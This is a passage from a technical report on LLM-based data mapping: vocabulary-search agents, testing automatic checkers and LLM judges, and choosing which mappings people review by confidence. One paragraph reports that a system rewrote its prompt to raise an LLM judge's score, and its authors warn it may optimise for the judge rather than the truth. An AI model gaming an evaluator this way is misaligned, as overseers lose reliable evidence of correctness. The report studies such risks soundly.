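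The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of live access, because the baseline never saw the full template. The gain from fetching it may come simply from having more information. Huang and colleagues found the same problem in earlier work on self-correction. A team whose template fits in a prompt might do just as well by pasting it in, provided someone keeps the copy up to date. The case for a search tool is stronger for a vocabulary with hundreds of thousands of terms, which won't fit in a prompt. *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization* (2025) describes a similar agent that searches OMOP's vocabulary service.

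The tools also made the answers more consistent. Over three runs, ARMS gave the same answer every time for 95.4% of vocabulary-bound fields, compared with 78.7% for the baseline. A cheaper GPT model, a more expensive one and an open-weight model run on local hardware did about as well on these fields in smaller tests on four types of experiment. GPT-5.6-Terra took less than a minute and cost about 8 US cents per record, at a half-price rate.

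All the records came from one project, and Hardi and colleagues also developed the template system that ARMS uses. Other standards may be less complete or harder for software to read.

### Why recall was lower on distinct values

The 0.80 recall on vocabulary-bound fields depends heavily on repeated values. Every record of an RNA sequencing experiment, for example, lists "RNA" as the molecule type, so a model that gets this right once will probably keep getting it right. The 839 records contain only 200 distinct vocabulary-bound values. When the researchers gave each of these equal weight, ARMS's recall was 0.67 and the baseline's was 0.30.

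One reason for the 0.67 is that some answers weren't in the old records. ARMS and the biologist disagreed in 103 distinct ways on vocabulary-bound fields, and in 59 of these ARMS left the field blank because the record didn't establish the value. In one case, the record identified one kit used in an experiment but not the kit used to label the samples. The biologist filled in the missing kit, apparently from other documents. A vocabulary search can't show which of the permitted kits the laboratory used.

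Another reason is that some of the biologist's values weren't on the template's lists, so an agent that follows the template can't reproduce them. When the researchers removed every field where this happened, recall on distinct values rose to 0.85.

The true figure for valid reference values may be somewhat lower than 0.85. The researchers removed each affected field from all records of that experiment type, including records where the biologist's value was valid. Many of these fields were for chemical kits, where old records often lack detail, so removing them probably excluded some difficult cases along with the faulty ones.

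### How the errors changed

Access to the standard changed both the number and the kinds of errors. The table counts each distinct disagreement with the biologist once per experiment type, however many records it affects.

| Disagreement | Baseline | ARMS |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution: a different value | 491 | 98 |
| Omission: a blank where the biologist had a value | 138 | 304 |
| Insertion: a value where the biologist had a blank | 86 | 59 |
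| Total | 715 | 461 |

More than two-thirds of the baseline's disagreements were substitutions, while about two-thirds of ARMS's were omissions. This is a clear improvement with respect to silent errors, because a team can list a table's blank fields but not its wrong values. Blanks can still be mistakes, so an audit should include some of them.

ARMS left many fields blank because it was instructed to prefer an empty field to a value that breaks the template, and not to supply missing details. The baseline's instructions followed the same general procedures, but it didn't have the template, so it often couldn't detect values that broke the rules. An instruction to leave doubtful fields blank probably works better if the model has access to the rules for each field.

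Most of the omissions were in one field, the tissue sample identifier. In 205 cases the biologist had kept an old identifier, such as "STAN0003-SI-2-12", that didn't fit the template's pattern, and ARMS left the field empty. The other fields had only 99 omissions combined. The omissions therefore don't mean that ARMS overlooked information twice as often as the baseline did.

Other blanks came from vague source values. One record gave a kit as "NovaSeq 6000 S4 Reagent", and the vocabulary search returned several versions that the name could refer to. The agent left the field blank rather than guess. Every candidate was a permitted value, so a wrong guess would have passed a vocabulary check.

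### Values copied from the wrong field

ARMS made errors that look valid. In 48 of its 59 insertions, it filled a field that the biologist had left blank with a value from a related source field. For example, it used the number of copying cycles for a DNA library as the number of cycles for indexing the samples, which is a separate laboratory step. Both fields hold a small whole number, so a type check can't detect the error. In another 46 cases, ARMS replaced the biologist's value with one from elsewhere in the record, such as the link to a different laboratory protocol.

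All but three of these 94 cases were in fields with no vocabulary to check against. A vocabulary helps prevent this kind of error, because a value copied from an unrelated field is unlikely to be a permitted term. Numbers, dates, identifiers and links don't have this protection, which is probably also why the date and identifier errors in health data went undetected.

Some of these disagreements may not be errors. In one type of imaging experiment, the biologist had left the total run time blank, and ARMS calculated it from the recorded start and end times. The result may well be right, but if the machine stood idle for part of that period, the calculated time would be too long, and nothing in the template would show it.

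### When the reference standard breaks the rules

The project deliberately kept the old sample identifiers because its policy was to keep useful partial information even if it didn't meet the standard. This makes sense for anyone who needs to trace a sample, but it distorted the scores. Models got credit for copying the identifier without checking it and lost a point for following the template.

Hardi and colleagues checked the biologist's records against the template and found violations in 33 combinations of field and experiment type. After they removed those fields, ARMS's overall precision rose from 0.93 to 0.95 and its recall from 0.85 to 0.89. The baseline's scores fell by about a point each, partly because it lost credit for copying invalid values.

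A team that tests a mapping process against expert mappings should first run its automatic checks on the expert mappings. If any of them fail, the team needs to decide whether the experts or the rules are wrong before it scores a model. For example, a pattern that rejects the only identifier a laboratory has may be too strict.

### Comparing the output with source records

Checking a mapping's meaning requires comparing it with the source. *EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converts hospital records to research formats and links every output entry to the source rows it came from. These links let software test whether the output agrees with the source, as well as whether it is valid.

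A doctor may order a drug that the pharmacy never supplies, and the pharmacy may supply one that the patient never takes. If a conversion records a supplied drug as taken, the result fits the schema even though the patient may not have taken the drug. EHR2Trace keeps the order, the supply and the dose given as separate events.

To test the checks, the developers introduced 28 faults of kinds that row counts and schema checks would miss. The full set of 55 checks found all 28. When they removed the 21 checks that compare the output with separately stored evidence, such as source rows and the project's written rules, the remaining checks found only 13, which suggests that catching such faults depends heavily on keeping that evidence. A standard quality dashboard for OMOP data found five of the nine faults that reached the OMOP tables. The same team chose the faults and wrote the checks, so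 the system would probably miss more in practice.

These checks can only test a mapping against what someone has written down. If a written rule wrongly maps "II" to "Stage III", an output that follows the rule will pass. Yang and colleagues leave clinical interpretation to the data's owners and to experts in the field. The source's labels can be wrong too. One hospital's dataset had a temperature column labelled Celsius, but the values made sense only in Fahrenheit. The team treated them as Fahrenheit, recorded the decision and flagged the affected values.

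### What an agent should do when evidence is missing

When no check can establish an item's meaning, the agent should keep the original value, leave the target field blank and log the reason.

The original value needs its own column so that it can be preserved without breaking the template. The HuBMAP biologist kept old identifiers in the target field, which broke the template. ARMS followed the template by leaving the field blank, but this removed the identifier from the converted field. EHR2Trace uses separate columns for source and standardized measurements. If a value is implausible, it keeps the recorded number and unit, leaves the standardized value empty and adds a flag.

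The log should say why the field is blank, because different reasons call for different action. The target may have no equivalent, in which case more searching won't help. There may be several candidates and nothing to choose between them, or the source field may itself be empty. ARMS treats an empty source field as unknown, never as "not applicable", since nobody has established that the question didn't apply. For the vague kit name, a log entry could look like this:

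| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Source value | "NovaSeq 6000 S4 Reagent" |
| Target value | Blank |
| Reason | Several permitted kits match, and the record doesn't give the version |
| What would settle it | The product number |

The agent should also stop after a fixed number of attempts. Shen's models fixed most violations on the first retry and a few more on the second, but none on the third. Further attempts give the model more chances to find a value that could pass the check despite being wrong. LabBridge sends unresolved items to an expert, and EHR2Trace puts unmatched terms in a review queue. EHR2Trace also lets a model suggest mappings, but adds them to the saved mappings only after a person approves them.

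Leaving standard codes blank can make records harder to find. On a sample of 100 patients' records, EHR2Trace assigned standard codes to 18.9% of its OMOP rows, while an earlier published conversion assigned them to 98.3%. The two conversions produced different sets of rows, and much of the gap comes from bedside measurements, for which EHR2Trace mostly kept the hospital's own codes. An analyst who searched only for standard codes would miss those measurements.

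Blanks can also distort comparisons if one hospital documents its data less well than another and so has more of them. An analyst can use the log to count the blanks by hospital and by reason before deciding whether to exclude them. If someone later finds the product number for a kit, the team can fill in the blank and look for other records from the same laboratory with the same vague name.

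## Testing an automatic checker before it may change data

When a checker wrongly flags a correct mapping and sends it back to the model, the model can replace it with an incorrect one. A team therefore needs to test the checker as well as the model before the checker's flags can change any data.

### A test procedure

The test needs a sample of the process's own output, with the right answers supplied by experts. The team then takes these steps:

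1. Run the checker on every item, without letting it change anything.
2. Count the catch rate (the share of wrong items it flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of right items it flags).
3. Compare its flags with the same number of flags placed at random, and with the cheapest check already in use.
4. On a copy of the data, let each flag trigger a revision exactly as it would in the real process.
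5. Count the wrong items that the revisions fixed and the right items that they corrupted.

Comparing a checker with random flags helps avoid overrating it. Suppose 150 of 1,000 mappings are wrong and a checker flags 200 mappings, 34 of them wrong. Flagging 200 mappings at random would find about 30 errors, so the checker finds only about four more. A checker does better than chance only if its catch rate is higher than its false-alarm rate.

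Comparing the new checker with a cheaper one, such as a vocabulary lookup, shows what the new checker adds. If the lookup already finds every nonexistent code, a language model that finds only those codes adds expense without catching more errors.

### Seven models and a protein database

*What Does an Ontology Catch?* follows most of this procedure, but its agents query databases rather than map data. Each agent receives a question in plain English, writes a query for the public protein database UniProt, and submits the result as its answer. A checker then passes or flags the answer. If the answer is flagged, the agent tries once more.

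The results are relevant to mappings because an agent writing a query has to work out which of the database's fields and categories correspond to the words in the question, much as a schema matcher pairs a column with a field. The errors are also similar. In an invented example from the study, the question is who founded Dublin, but the query returns people born there. The query runs and every entry has the right type, so it passes a schema check, as would a tumour's diameter entered in the field for its depth.

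The exact rates may not carry over to data mappings, because an agent can check a query by running another and looking at the rows, while a model checking a mapping may have no new evidence to use.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and five open-weight models: two from Qwen and one each from GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek. Each model answered 210 questions three times, which gave 4,410 answers. The checks could read the query in 3,383 of them, and about 524 of those (15.5%) were wrong.

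The rules for the checks came from three kinds of ontology. UniProt's experts publish the curated one. The data-derived one summarizes the patterns that occur at least five times in the database. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the third kind from that summary and some sample records, in three separate drafts. The researchers also tried an LLM judge, a language model that reads the question, query and result and decides whether the answer is correct. Each of the seven models judged its own answers. The check that needed the least computation was to try again whenever a query returned nothing.

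The table gives the results on the agents' real answers. The last two columns count answers after one retry. For the model-written drafts, the precision and counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Precision of flags | Fixed | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 31.3% | 40 | 83 |
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17.1% | 28 | 5 |
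| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 29.9% | 3 | 1 |
| Model-written, first draft | 6.7% | 3.2% | 28% | 4 | 22 |
| Model-written, second draft | 8.6% | 6.6% | 19% | 6 | 24 |
| Model-written, third draft | 43.4% | 24.3% | 25% | 70 | 42 |
| Query returned nothing | 2.5% | 0.1% | 81.3% | 2 | 0 |

### What the judge's flags were worth

The judge flagged about 211 of the 524 wrong answers and 463 of the 2,859 right ones, so 31.3% of its 674 flags were correct, as shown in the table. Random flags would have been correct 15.5% of the time, so the judge did twice as well as chance. More than two-thirds of its flags were still false alarms, because right answers outnumbered wrong ones by more than five to one.

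Google requires the automatic checks in its code review to keep false positives below 10%, because programmers stop trusting tools that are often wrong. Every ontology check in the study, and the judge, far exceeded that limit on these questions.

Precision depends heavily on how many errors there are to find. If the judge kept the same catch and false-alarm rates on other data, 1,000 answers would give these results:

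| Share of answers wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Precision of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 154 | 12% |
| 15.5% | 62 | 137 | 31% |
| 50% | 202 | 81 | 71% |

Precision depends on how common errors are, so a checker that looks precise on a difficult pilot dataset can produce mostly false alarms on an easier one. The catch and false-alarm rates are more useful to record, because a team can use them to estimate precision at a new error rate. These rates can also change with the data, so the estimate is only a starting point.

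### When better flags do more harm

The agents had 43 fewer right answers after acting on the judge's flags and 23 more after acting on the curated ontology's flags. Yet the ontology's flags were only 1.6 percentage points more precise than random ones, a difference that could be chance.

The result of acting depends on what happens after the flag as well as on who gets flagged:

net change = wrong items flagged × share fixed − right items flagged × share corrupted

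This is the break-even calculation for self-correction, applied only to the flagged items. For the judge, it gives 211 × 19% − 463 × 18%, or 40 − 83 = −43. For the curated ontology, it gives 99 × 28% − 480 × 1%, or 28 − 5 = 23. The two checks raised almost the same number of false alarms, but the agents lost the right answer after almost one in five of the judge's false alarms, compared with about 1% of the ontology's.

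The study doesn't establish why. The ontology's message named a rule and the part of the query that broke it, which an agent could look up, whereas the judge gave its reason for doubting the answer. Because the judge and the agent were the same model, the agent may have been prone to accept the judge's mistaken reasons. The judge may also have flagged harder questions, where a second attempt is more likely to go wrong whatever the message. Some of the corrupted answers may be retries that produced no answer, since the study counted those as wrong too.

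The researchers also reran the retries on answers the curated ontology had flagged, this time with the plain message "Please re-check your answer." The agents fixed about 20 answers and corrupted one. Since the flags were close to random, much of the gain probably came from a second attempt with database access, and little from the ontology. Retrying a random selection of answers would have tested this, but the study reports no such run. A team testing a mapping checker should include one, because if revising randomly chosen mappings helps just as much, the checker's selection adds no benefit.

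The model-written ontologies give a further reason not to judge a checker by its flags alone. The first draft's flags were slightly more precise than the third's, but acting on them lost 18 right answers, while acting on the third's gained 28. The same model wrote all three drafts by the same method, so one can learn little about one draft by testing another.

### Why published schemas flag right answers

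Two annotators examined 32 false alarms raised by checks against the curated ontologies of four databases, and confirmed that all 32 flagged answers were right. Most of these answers used a term that the database contains but its ontology does not declare. In Rhea, a database of chemical reactions, the ontology leaves out four properties that the data use at least 15,000 times each. A check that requires every term to be declared will reject any correct answer that needs one of these properties.

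Most of the other false alarms came from treating definitions as requirements. An ontology might state that anything with a birth date is a person. Under the usual rules for ontologies, software can then infer that an entry with a birth date is a person, even without that label. A check that treats the statement as a requirement rejects the entry because the label is missing.

Sometimes the ontology is wrong about its own data. UniProt's ontology defines one field as holding decimal numbers, but all 139 of the field's values are whole numbers. On a private database, the curated check flagged 56% to 73% of the correct answers from six of the models. After an expert spent three hours matching 115 of the ontology's terms to the names used in the data, the check flagged 70% to 85%. The matching may have increased these false alarms by bringing more of the ontology's faulty rules into use.

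A mapping standard can cause the same problem, as when the HuBMAP template rejected identifiers that the project had deliberately kept. Deriving the rules from the data makes the checker much less likely to reject correct data. On UniProt's real answers, the data-derived ontology flagged only 3.5% of the correct ones, but it caught few errors. Rules derived from old mappings will also permit any mistake that appears in them often enough.

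### How planted errors mislead

Real errors are scarce and experts have to find them, so developers often test checkers by planting errors in correct outputs. In the UniProt study, judges caught about 98% of planted errors that changed the answer, compared with 40.3% of real ones.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 judged the planted errors, while each of the seven models judged its own real answers, so weaker judges may account for some of the gap. Another part of the study gives a closer comparison. Sonnet caught 98.7% of the planted errors, but when it judged its own answers to questions written by people, it caught 53.2% of the wrong ones on UniProt and 29.6% on Rhea. This comparison is also imperfect, because those questions were much harder and Sonnet may be lenient with its own work.

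The planted errors were also easier to detect, because most of them made the query return nothing. Retrying after an empty result would have caught 79% of the planted errors but only 2.5% of the real ones, which typically returned plausible rows.

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, tested a system that answers questions from databases and withholds answers that score badly on a set of checks. It withheld 70% to 100% of the answers with planted errors, depending on the type of error, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers it had produced itself. It also withheld 35.7% of the right answers. A language model decided which answers were right, so these rates are approximate.

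One of the checks in that system looked for unsupported claims and flagged 30% of answers. The flagged answers were right 71.9% of the time, almost the same as the 72.9% for all answers. The unsupported claims were real faults, but they were mostly in the commentary around the answer and barely helped predict whether the answer was right. A mapping checker could have the same problem if it flagged weak explanations instead of wrong mappings.

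A set of planted errors may also leave out the kinds that a checker is worst at finding. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges on clinical notes that AI tools write from recorded consultations. They measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below a sound version of the same note, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flawed note contained something false, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it left something out.

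Mappings can also omit details. For example, the Thai coding system dropped "child C" from a diagnosis of cirrhosis. Fox and colleagues improved detection of such omissions in consultation notes by having a model list the facts in the consultation and then check the note for each one. The better of their two methods found 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound notes. A mapping checker could similarly list the details in a source term, such as body part, severity and specimen, and look for each in the target's definition.

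Planted errors can be faulty themselves. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes test items for which a language model had written the wrong answers. These items produced a false drop of 32 percentage points in one judge's accuracy between languages, which persisted when the test grew from 50 items to 500. Ballı recommends changing a known right answer by a fixed rule, because software can then confirm that each item contains the intended error. Removing information is harder to verify. When Fox and colleagues tried to delete every trace of a fact from a note, 55 of 126 attempts failed their checks, often because the fact still appeared elsewhere.

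Software can plant errors in mappings by replacing a correct code with a close neighbour, such as age at diagnosis with age at onset. Testing a set of checks on planted errors is a good way to find out which kinds of error they catch. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), rules caught 71% of planted errors in the work of clinical agents, a majority vote of LLM judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. The higher combined rate is evidence that rules and judges find different errors. Because these figures don't estimate how many real errors the checks would find, a team should report them next to the catch rate on real errors.

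### A test on real mappings

*Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a language model as a checker of concept mappings. LogMap, conventional software that matches the terms of two vocabularies, first listed its uncertain matches. The language model then read each uncertain pair, with synonyms and a broader category for each term, and decided whether the two terms meant the same thing.

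The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rejected an average of 72.8% of the wrong mappings and 17.8% of the right ones across nine biomedical tasks. With the tasks pooled, about 76% of its rejections were correct, compared with 49% for random rejections. The UniProt judge's figure was 31.3%, but much of the difference arises because errors were more common among the mappings Gemini checked. LogMap sent it only doubtful matches, about half of which were wrong.

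Acting on the verdicts raised the share of LogMap's final mappings that were correct from 81.1% to 85.1%, but lowered the share of reference mappings that LogMap found from 69.1% to 68.3%. This design removes rejected mappings without replacing them, so a false alarm loses a correct mapping but doesn't add a wrong one. This makes rejection safer than revision, provided that someone notices the missing mapping.

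Lushnei and colleagues also simulated reviewers who gave the wrong verdict at random at a fixed rate. The model did about as well overall as a simulated reviewer who was wrong 20% of the time. Even one who was wrong 30% of the time improved on LogMap alone. This is plausible because half the mappings under review were wrong.

The averages don't show how badly the checker did on one task, which matched an anatomy vocabulary to SNOMED CT. The model rejected 52% of the correct mappings, and LogMap did worse with the checker than without it. On a task that matched genetic and rare diseases, the same model and prompt rejected only 6% of the correct mappings. A team that maps to several vocabularies should test the checker on each.

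Some of a checker's apparent mistakes are cases where the reference standard is debatable. *GenOM* (Song, Chen and Schmidt, 2026) describes a similar system that accepted "Biperiden hydrochloride" as equivalent to "Biperiden". This was a real miss, because the first is a specific salt of the second. The system also rejected a match between "Quetiapine-containing product" and "Quetiapine". This counts as a false alarm because the reference standard treats the two as equivalent, but a product and its active ingredient are different things. An expert should review some of the disagreements and decide whether the checker or the standard was right before anyone relies on the counts.

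### Agreement between judges and people

Developers often justify an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with people. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In *Supporting System Testing with a Multi-Agent LLM-based Framework for Knowledge Graph Extraction*, Pan, Dadkhah and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 both to extract instructions from 50 network switch manuals and to judge the results. One of the three tasks, linking each step in a manual's outline to the corresponding detailed steps, is similar to mapping. The judge's agreement with human evaluators, measured by kappa, was 0.80, 0.76 and 0.72 on the three tasks. The human evaluators, two of the paper's authors, agreed with each other more closely, with kappas from 0.90 to 0.96.

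Values in this range are conventionally called "substantial" agreement, but they don't show whether a judge misses errors or raises false alarms. Suppose experts find 50 wrong mappings in 1,000, and two judges check the same mappings.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong mappings flagged | 31 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Right mappings flagged | 0 of 950 | 30 of 950 |
| Agreement with the experts | 98.1% | 97.0% |
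| Kappa | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Judge A misses 19 errors but raises no false alarms, while Judge B finds every error but also flags 30 correct mappings for revision. Their kappas are almost identical, but a team worried about silent errors would want B, and a team that planned to act on the flags automatically might prefer A.

Pan and colleagues examined the disagreements, which is more informative than the kappa. Many concerned categories or formatting. In some cases, the judge flagged symbols as missing when GPT-5 had copied them correctly. On one task, the judge also failed to flag two real errors.

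Agreement measured on first outputs may not last once a system revises its work to raise the judge's score. When the judge scored a manual below 0.9, Pan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the extraction prompt and rerun the extraction. This happened seven times, and the final score was higher every time, though in two cases it dropped after the first rewrite. The same judge scored the outputs before and after, and on the step-linking task many of the faults it reported were probably false alarms. Pan and colleagues warn that such a system can optimize for the judge's criteria instead of the truth. To rule this out, experts would have to score the revised outputs, ideally without knowing which version they were reading.

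The reviewers' expertise also matters. Song and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to score definitions of medical terms, then inspected the scores for 200 terms and found them highly consistent with their own assessments. They acknowledge that they aren't medical experts and sometimes consulted other language models about unfamiliar terms. An informal check like this can expose absurd scores, but it can't show that an automatic judge can tell similar diagnoses apart.

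### Flagging, proposing and overwriting

A checker doesn't need to be equally good for every job. A false flag wastes a reviewer's time, while a false correction can damage the data. Three levels of permission follow from the test:

| Permission | What the test should show | What the process should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Flag an item | The checker beats random flags and finds real errors that cheaper checks miss | Time for someone to read the flags |
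| Propose a change | The proposals include enough repairs to justify reviewing them | The original value and the source evidence, next to the proposal |
| Overwrite a value | Repairs clearly outnumber corruptions on real outputs of the same kind | The original value, and a record that allows the team to reverse the change |

The UniProt judge would be good enough to flag answers for human review. A reviewer would find one error in about every three flagged answers, compared with one in every six or seven chosen at random. But the judge did not flag about 60% of the wrong answers, so the absence of a flag should not count as approval.

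Whether the checker should propose changes depends on who reviews them. A reviewer who judged all 40 repairs and 83 harmful changes correctly would gain the agents 40 right answers. A reviewer who accepted every repair would need to reject at least 44 of the harmful changes to produce a net gain. Reviewers might manage this if they can consult the source documentation, but might not if they see only two plausible field names.

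The judge clearly shouldn't overwrite anything. The case for allowing changes is stronger with the curated ontology, which led to 28 repairs and five corruptions, a positive balance even if each corruption counts double. But the gain is only about half a percentage point over all 4,410 answers, and it may not hold in other settings. When the researchers put the data-derived ontology in the prompt and kept the curated one as the check, one retry raised one Qwen model's accuracy by 1.6 points on UniProt but lowered it by 3.8 points on a company's database.

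A checker should be allowed to overwrite data only for specific kinds of change on specific types of data. Notation changes are good candidates. For example, changing "BD" to "BID" for a drug taken twice a day has one right result, which software can confirm. Replacing one valid field with another needs much stronger evidence, from a test with many real examples of that change. Even if revisions corrupt none of 300 correct mappings that the checker flagged, the true corruption rate could still be about 1%.

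When the model, prompt, vocabulary edition or data source changes, the checker should go back to flagging until the team has repeated the test.

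## Choosing which mappings a person must read

When a checker can only flag mappings or propose changes, people make the final decisions. They rarely have time to read every mapping, so they have to choose which ones to read, and the ones most likely to be wrong aren't always the best choice.

### When a mapping is worth reading

A mapping is worth reviewing if:

chance it is wrong × cost of the error × chance that review catches it > cost of the review

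Suppose reading a mapping takes $2 of an expert's time, the expert catches 80% of errors, and each wrong row in the finished table costs the project 10 cents.

| Recorded value | Rows | Cost if the mapping is wrong | Worth reading if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| "II" | 2,000 | $200 | 1.25% |
| A less common spelling | 100 | $10 | 25% |
| A rare spelling | 3 | $0.30 | Never |

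If the model has a 2% chance of being wrong about "II", reading that mapping saves $3.20 on average, more than the $2 it costs. If the model has a 20% chance of being wrong about the less common spelling, reading that mapping saves only $1.60. A process that sent people only the low-confidence mappings would make the wrong choice both times.

Row counts don't fully measure the harm a wrong mapping can do. The swapped codes in the COPD trial reversed its result because they defined the two study groups. Whatever the model's confidence, a person should review values that define a study group and rare spellings that might account for all the known cases of a rare tumour. Reviewers should usually check column matches before value mappings, because work on a column's values is useless if the column is wrong.

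The chance that a reviewer catches an error depends on what information they can see. For an ambiguous column like Country, finding the study's documentation would be a better use of time than reviewing the mapping.

### Signals for sorting

To apply the rule, a team needs to estimate how likely each mapping is to be wrong. The table lists five signals that the team can get from a language model or a matching algorithm. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and models write one token at a time.

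| Signal | What it measures | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's reply when asked how sure it is | Often too high, and similar for right and wrong answers |
| Token probabilities | How strongly the model favoured the text of its answer | Too high until someone recalibrates them, and often unavailable from commercial services |
| Agreement across repeated runs | Whether the model gives the same answer each time | A consistent mistake looks certain |
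| Margin between top candidates | How far the best candidate's score is ahead of the next | The right answer may not be on the list |
| Second verification prompt | Whether the model accepts its answer when asked to check it | The model may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error |

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

A confidence signal is well calibrated if its levels match how often the model is right, so about 90% of answers with 90% confidence are correct. It ranks well if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. The decision rule needs calibrated numbers, but a team that only wants to read the most doubtful mappings first needs good ranking.

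Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured models' confidence in two ways. They gave four models, including GPT-4o, 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They then showed each model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They also recorded the probability the model had given to its chosen option.

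Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Signal | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.16–0.27 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.03 or less | 0.53–0.60 |
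| Token probability | 0.24–0.39 | 0.63–0.75 |
| Token probability, recalibrated | 0.03–0.11 | 0.63–0.75 |

Before recalibration, token probabilities were worse calibrated than stated confidence for three of the four models. The researchers then used 1,000 other questions with known answers to learn how to adjust the numbers, which brought the token probabilities down to 0.03–0.11. Stated confidence improved just as much when they did this, so comparing 0.03–0.11 with the 0.16–0.27 for unadjusted stated confidence doesn't show that token probabilities are better calibrated.

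The main advantage of token probabilities was that they ranked answers better than stated confidence did. Stated confidence ranked them only slightly better than chance, so sorting mappings by it would be little better than having people read them in random order. Recalibration can't improve the ranking because it changes the scores but not the order of the answers.

Newer models do somewhat better. Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, had GPT-5.5 judge each answer option in 1,000 medical questions as true, false or unknown, and give its confidence. The calibration error was 0.085 and the AUROC was 0.69.

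Letting a model answer "unknown" is simpler than asking it for a number, but the model may give that answer too often or too rarely. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to skip questions without a clearly correct answer, it skipped 57%, yet its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. GPT-5.5 answered "unknown" too rarely. In a version of the medical test where it wrote out its reasoning first, it gave that answer for 2.4% of the options and was wrong about another 5.7%, so someone who read only the unknowns would have missed most of the errors.

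A mapping process could look up its doubtful items, have the model judge them again, and send people only those that remain unclear. Ranjan and colleagues did something similar with questions that GPT-5.5 answered "unknown". They looked up the option in SNOMED CT and had the model judge the question again, and accuracy rose from 92.0% to 96.2%. In a smaller test without the lookup, judging again added only 0.2 percentage points.

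### Asking the model to check its answer

In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested whether a second prompt gives a better confidence signal than token probabilities. Five small open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions, then judged whether each of their answers was true or false. Phalod used the probability a model gave to "True" as its confidence in the answer.

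The results varied widely. For Qwen-7B on school science questions, AUROC rose from 0.555 with token probabilities to 0.886 with the second prompt. For TinyLlama on questions about common misconceptions, it fell from 0.562 to 0.363. A score below 0.5 means wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones, so a reviewer who started with the lowest-confidence answers would have found fewer errors than one who picked at random.

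The benefit also depended on how Phalod combined the token probabilities. An answer usually has several tokens, and the scores above use the average across them. Summing the log-probabilities instead often gave a much better signal without a second prompt. The table shows Qwen-7B's error rate on the half of its answers with the highest confidence.

| Questions | Averaged token probabilities | Second prompt | Summed token probabilities |
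|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 36.2% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| Common misconceptions | 39.2% | 35.1% | 25.7% |

The summed scores sometimes selected a different answer, so part of their advantage may come from better answers rather than better sorting. Still, a team that can get token probabilities should test them before adding a second prompt. Averaging may be especially unhelpful for long field names. Once a model has written "tumor_largest_dimension", the rest of the name is almost certain, and those easy tokens raise the average even if the choice of field was uncertain.

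Phalod also tested the margin between the two most probable options. It was competitive in a few cases on the misconception questions but didn't consistently match the better signals. In mapping, a small margin may only mean that the vocabulary contains two near-identical codes. A wrong field can also have a large margin if the right one isn't among the candidates.

### Agreement across repeated runs

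Repeating a prompt shows how stable the model's answer is. Lepoint, Mansur and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Data Entry Errors*, had Claude Haiku 3.5 compare database entries with the supplier agreements that staff had copied them from. They planted an error in each of 168 entries and asked about every entry three times. By taking the majority answer, they caught 167 of the errors and had no false alarms on the original entries.

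The runs agreed much more often on some kinds of entry than others. For the start and end dates of agreements, all three runs caught 49 of 50 errors. For purchase commitments, all three caught only 12 of 86, and two out of three caught another 73. A single run would have missed about 29% of the commitment errors, so repetition helped. But under a rule such as "review anything without full agreement", people would review few of the date errors and most of the commitment errors, so a team should check how often runs agree on each type of field.

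In the one remaining case, all three runs approved the wrong value. Comparing repeated runs can show that a model is unsure, but it can't expose a mistake the model makes every time, such as always reading Age as age at onset.

### Low calibration error with confident mistakes

The calibration study closest to data mapping is about entity matching, which means deciding whether two records describe the same thing. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) trained RoBERTa, a small, older language model, to match records of products, research papers, songs and companies.

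The calibration error was low, from about 0.004 to 0.055 across six datasets. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a number chosen on labelled data, reduced it by up to 24%. These results are much better than those for stated confidence, probably in part because RoBERTa was trained for the task on labelled pairs, with thousands of pairs for most datasets.

But the average calibration error hides large errors in some confidence groups. On the product data, the average was 0.019, while the gap between confidence and reality in the worst group was 0.93. The average gives little weight to such groups because they contain few pairs. The model gave almost every pair a probability close to 0 or 1, and most pairs were non-matches. Its wrong answers often had the same extreme confidence as its right ones, so sorting by confidence wouldn't have helped a reviewer find those mistakes.

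### Reading 200 mappings out of 1,000

Suppose a model makes 1,000 mappings, 80 of them wrong, and an expert has time to read 200. The team has a well-calibrated confidence score for each mapping.

| Group | Average confidence | Mappings | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident | 75% | 200 | 50 |
| Middle | 94% | 300 | 18 |
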